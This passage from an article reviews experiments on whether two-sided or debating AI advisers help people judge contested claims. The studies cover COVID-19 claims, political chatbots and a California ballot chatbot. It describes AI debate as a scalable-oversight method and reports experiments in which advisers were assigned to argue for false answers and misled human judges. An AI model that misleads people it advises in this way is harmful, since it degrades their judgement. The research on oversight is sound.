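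Movement towards the middle is harder to assess. Someone who lowers her rated support for denser housing from 90 to 75 after hearing the other side may have corrected an overconfident view, or she may have given up a well-founded one because the model produced more claims than she could check.

An attitude scale can also miss harm. If a resident already opposes apartments and the chatbot gives her only reasons to oppose them, her score may not change. She could still become more certain than the evidence allows and less able to understand neighbours who disagree with her. To detect this, researchers would have to ask her how she now thinks apartments affect rents and how sure she is, and test whether she can argue the other side well enough to pass as one of its supporters (an ideological Turing test).

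## Whether seeing both cases helps people judge

If an answer helps the resident judge the zoning question better, her factual beliefs should become more accurate, her confidence should match her accuracy, and she should be able to state the case she disagrees with.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure, by asking questions with known answers and counting how many she gets right. Her confidence matches her accuracy if, for example, she is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number:

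Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of answers, *p* is how sure she is of each one (from 0 to 1), and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer she is 90% sure of adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so a score above 0.25 is worse than that of someone who has no idea and says so.

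The ideological Turing test measures how well a person can state the other side's case. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), at least three other participants read each debate or essay, tried to spot anyone defending a view they did not hold, and picked the most persuasive argument. Writers and debaters earned a bonus if most judges found them both sincere and persuasive. Many studies instead ask people how well they understand the other side, which is easier but relies on people judging their own understanding correctly.

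A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The resident might explain the fears of tenants' groups perfectly and still be wrong about how often new buildings raise nearby rents.

### Two AI advisers compared with one

The best evidence on accuracy comes from experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one of the two answers, chosen at random, so it is wrong about half the time.

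Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong beliefs. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Participants judged a claim true or false and said how confident they were. They then discussed it for three rounds with either two GPT-4o advisers on opposite sides or a single one, and judged it again. There were 448 sessions of each type. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

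| Participants | Two advisers, before | Two advisers, after | One adviser, before | One adviser, after | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate had an overall advantage of 10 percentage points over a single adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the result for sceptics was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by about 7 points after hearing two advisers debate. The advantages differ because the single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate.

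Much of the harm came from people abandoning correct answers. Mainstream participants went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser and 8.6% of sessions with two. Confidence also matched accuracy better after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335. But 0.231 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and participants were still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

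The result applies less to ordinary chatbots than the gap suggests, because developers do not build assistants to argue for a false answer half the time. Participants could also question both advisers, which someone reading a single two-sided answer cannot do.

### People correcting false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten less familiar subjects. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

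Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The two groups started ten points apart, so part of the improvement after debate may be because that group happened to start low. Their final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be chance, since the percentages suggest each group had only 80 to 90 people. The study supports the finding on COVID-19 claims but is not strong evidence by itself. It also shows that the benefit can be limited, since accuracy after debate was only about 8 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

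Some participants answered a different question on the same subject after the debate, which tested whether they had learned anything general. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but this difference was not significant either. Confident participants were somewhat more likely to be right. Of everyone who had read a debate on the question they answered, including people who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident.

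Combining several people's votes after they had read a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion in small groups did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). A neighbourhood meeting about a two-sided answer might therefore not improve on the judgements people had made alone, although these groups were discussing facts and had no local knowledge to share.

Language models did not benefit as reliably as people did. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers therefore cannot rely on a grader model to test whether two-sided answers help human readers.

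### The 2023 experiment

In one study, debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters were people, but not when they were GPT-4. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories and show the judge short quotations. With human debaters, mostly from New York University's debating team, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single human adviser. With GPT-4, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, a difference that was not significant.

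GPT-4 was a poor debater that repeated quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. It was also bad at defending false answers. When a single GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. A second adviser is more useful when the first can mislead people, which may be why later experiments with better models found an advantage in having two.

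The researchers also scored judges on confidence and speed:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The average score was −0.89 for human debate, −1.20 for AI debate and −1.16 for a single AI adviser. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average for judges who listened to GPT-4 in either format.

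Omissions are hard to overcome partly because judges don't always draw out the missing evidence. In 52% of the wrong judgements made after talking to a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. Judges also missed arguments when they heard both sides. In 38% of the wrong judgements after human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

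### Which parts of a policy question this evidence covers

The questions in all three experiments had known correct answers, unlike a zoning vote, which also depends on values. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work differently on political or ethical issues, and their judges started with no strong opinions.

The results apply most directly to facts that the resident could check, such as how many storeys the plan allows or what the Auckland study estimated. They apply less well to questions where the research is mixed, such as whether new buildings raise rents in poor neighbourhoods, because nobody can mark her answer as simply right or wrong. A prediction about her own street falls in between, because researchers could score it in ten years but neither adviser can know the answer now.

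Measures of accuracy do not apply to a person's values. If hearing both cases leads her to care more about tenants, she has not become more or less accurate. Researchers can still use the ideological Turing test to check whether she understands the values on each side, because the test does not require a correct answer to the policy question.

Debate may even be the wrong format for questions of value, because it requires a winner. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models about 900 questions that people disagree on or that nobody can answer, such as "Are DACA and the DREAM Act Good for America?" (both concern the legal status of immigrants who arrived as children). The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, at least when the prompt offered neutrality as an option. They were much more likely to take a side when they judged two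 opposing answers or debated the question. If a developer had models debate zoning and showed the resident only the verdict, it could be less neutral than a direct answer. The study involved no human judges, so it does not show whether debate also makes people more likely to take a side.

### Experiments on political questions

Few experiments have compared a deliberately balanced chatbot with a one-sided one. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, testing 83 people on the question of whether economic growth helps environmental protection. A balanced chatbot, built on GPT-3.5, gave one argument for the user's view and one against it in each reply. A second chatbot always disagreed with the user, and a third always agreed.

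Of the people who used the balanced chatbot, 31% changed their answer, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot disagreed with them and 33% of those whose chatbot agreed. Participants trusted the balanced and agreeing chatbots more than the disagreeing one. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, and about as many people changed their answer with the balanced chatbot as with the agreeing one, so much of the 31% might have changed their answer anyway. The figure also combines people who switched sides with people who became unsure. The researchers did not test participants' knowledge, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of change was an improvement.

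Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of understanding in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*. They had 527 Americans either argue with a chatbot or write an essay alone, on issues such as postal voting and trade unions. Some participants argued for their own view, so the chatbot gave them the opposing case. Others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it.

People who defended their own view against the chatbot reported understanding the other side's perspective better than people who defended theirs in an essay, by 0.74 standard deviations. They also moved further towards the other side's position, by 0.43 standard deviations. This result is relevant to the resident, who would most likely start from her own opinion and read her neighbours' reasons.

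The other results were less favourable. Among people who had to argue against their own view, those who used the chatbot reported less understanding of the other side than those who wrote an essay, by 0.53 standard deviations. Writing the opposing case may teach people more when no chatbot is rebutting it. Averaged over both tasks, the chatbot had no advantage over essay writing in understanding or in feelings towards opponents, and neither chatbot task produced a lasting gain in general empathy over the two sessions. Support for democratic norms also fell among people who defended their own view against the chatbot, compared with those who wrote an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so all these comparisons are rough, and they rely on questionnaires instead of an ideological Turing test.

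### What people learn from ordinary and nonpartisan chatbots

Larger experiments have measured political knowledge, although they did not vary how balanced the answers were. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 people in the UK to research climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19 with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. The changes were small, less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, similarly found that ChatGPT users learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people with no internet access, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

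Luettgau and colleagues tested one-sided chatbots on another 1,711 people. Telling GPT-4o to support the user's existing beliefs, or to argue for a randomly chosen side, made no difference to how much people learned. This suggests that one-sided answers don't always damage factual knowledge. The result may differ from the COVID-19 one because Rahman and colleagues' single adviser argued about the exact claim participants had to judge, and for the false answer half the time. A model that favours one side of the immigration debate can still give mostly true facts.

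The same study found no difference in extremism between chatbots and search engines, but the researchers counted a change only when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale. They would not have counted a person who went from mild to total agreement, although that is what most people mean by becoming more extreme.

The experiment closest to a real vote on housing covered three California ballot measures in 2024, including one to let cities expand rent control. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 voters either the state's official guide, which prints arguments for and against each measure, or a chatbot that answered questions from the same guide. On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, chatbot users had an error rate of 10.6%, compared with 24.3% for guide readers. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. The two groups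 did not differ on basic questions.

These benefits were gone a week later. Without either source in front of them, the two groups did equally well on a quiz and gave equally good reasons for how they planned to vote. The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on which way people voted. Because both groups had the same two-sided material, the experiment shows the value of being able to question a balanced source but doesn't test whether adding a second side to a one-sided source helps.

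People's opinions of balanced answers are a poor substitute for these measures, because readers can approve of an answer without judging the question any better afterwards. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested 20 issues and found an AI answer for each that did well with both sides. The 2,474 voters in Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* included users who rated a nonpartisan AI guide as accurate and unbiased.

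### Confusion and weak arguments

There is little evidence that reading both cases would leave the resident less able to decide. It could, however, make her take a weak case seriously because it appears beside a strong one, and there is clear evidence of this effect on questions of fact.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 participants. GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken some participants' views on issues including housing, while others had a non-political conversation. The political conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, with no evidence that they made anyone more confident. Discussing a policy with an AI may therefore leave people less sure, but this evidence is indirect because GPT-4 was trying to influence participants rather than give them balanced accounts.

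Seeing both cases can make a reader less confident without confusing her. If she was more certain than the research justifies, she judges better once she is less sure. The assistant's answer has failed only if she can no longer say which arguments matter to her.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants changed their answers in 24% to 28% of sessions after hearing two advisers, compared with 35% to 38% after hearing one. This does not suggest that the second adviser confused them. In the California experiment, chatbot users spent 80% longer looking into their own questions but were no more likely to say they had found an answer. Ash and colleagues interpret the extra time as engagement, though some of it could reflect difficulty getting a clear reply. The other group also had both sides' arguments, so seeing a second side cannot explain the extra time.

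In the COVID-19 experiment, a weak case gained from being presented beside a strong one. Among mainstream participants who began with the wrong answer, 77.5% corrected it when a single adviser argued for the truth. The published figures imply that only about 43% did so when a second adviser argued for the false answer.

Across all participants, the figures imply final accuracy of about 84% when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong, compared with 70% after debate. If *q* is the share of the time that a single adviser is right, and people respond to it in the same way whatever *q* is, then

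accuracy with one adviser = 84*q* + 37(1 − *q*)

This equals 70% when *q* is about 0.7. An adviser that is right more often would leave people better informed than a debate would, and one that is right 95% of the time would bring them to about 82%. The estimate is rough, since people might well trust a reliable adviser more. But it gives a practical as well as a principled reason to avoid false balance. When an assistant can reliably tell that a factual claim is false, it should say so instead of building a case for it.

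The calculation doesn't justify leaving out one side of the zoning dispute. In the debate experiments, one of the two answers was always false, so the second adviser could add nothing true to the conclusion. But supporters and opponents of apartments can both be right about different things, so a reader who sees only one case misses true information.

None of these experiments tested an answer that gives both cases and states which factual claims the evidence supports. Researchers could test this by giving one group a two-sided answer and another group the same answer with those statements added, then comparing how well each group judges the question.
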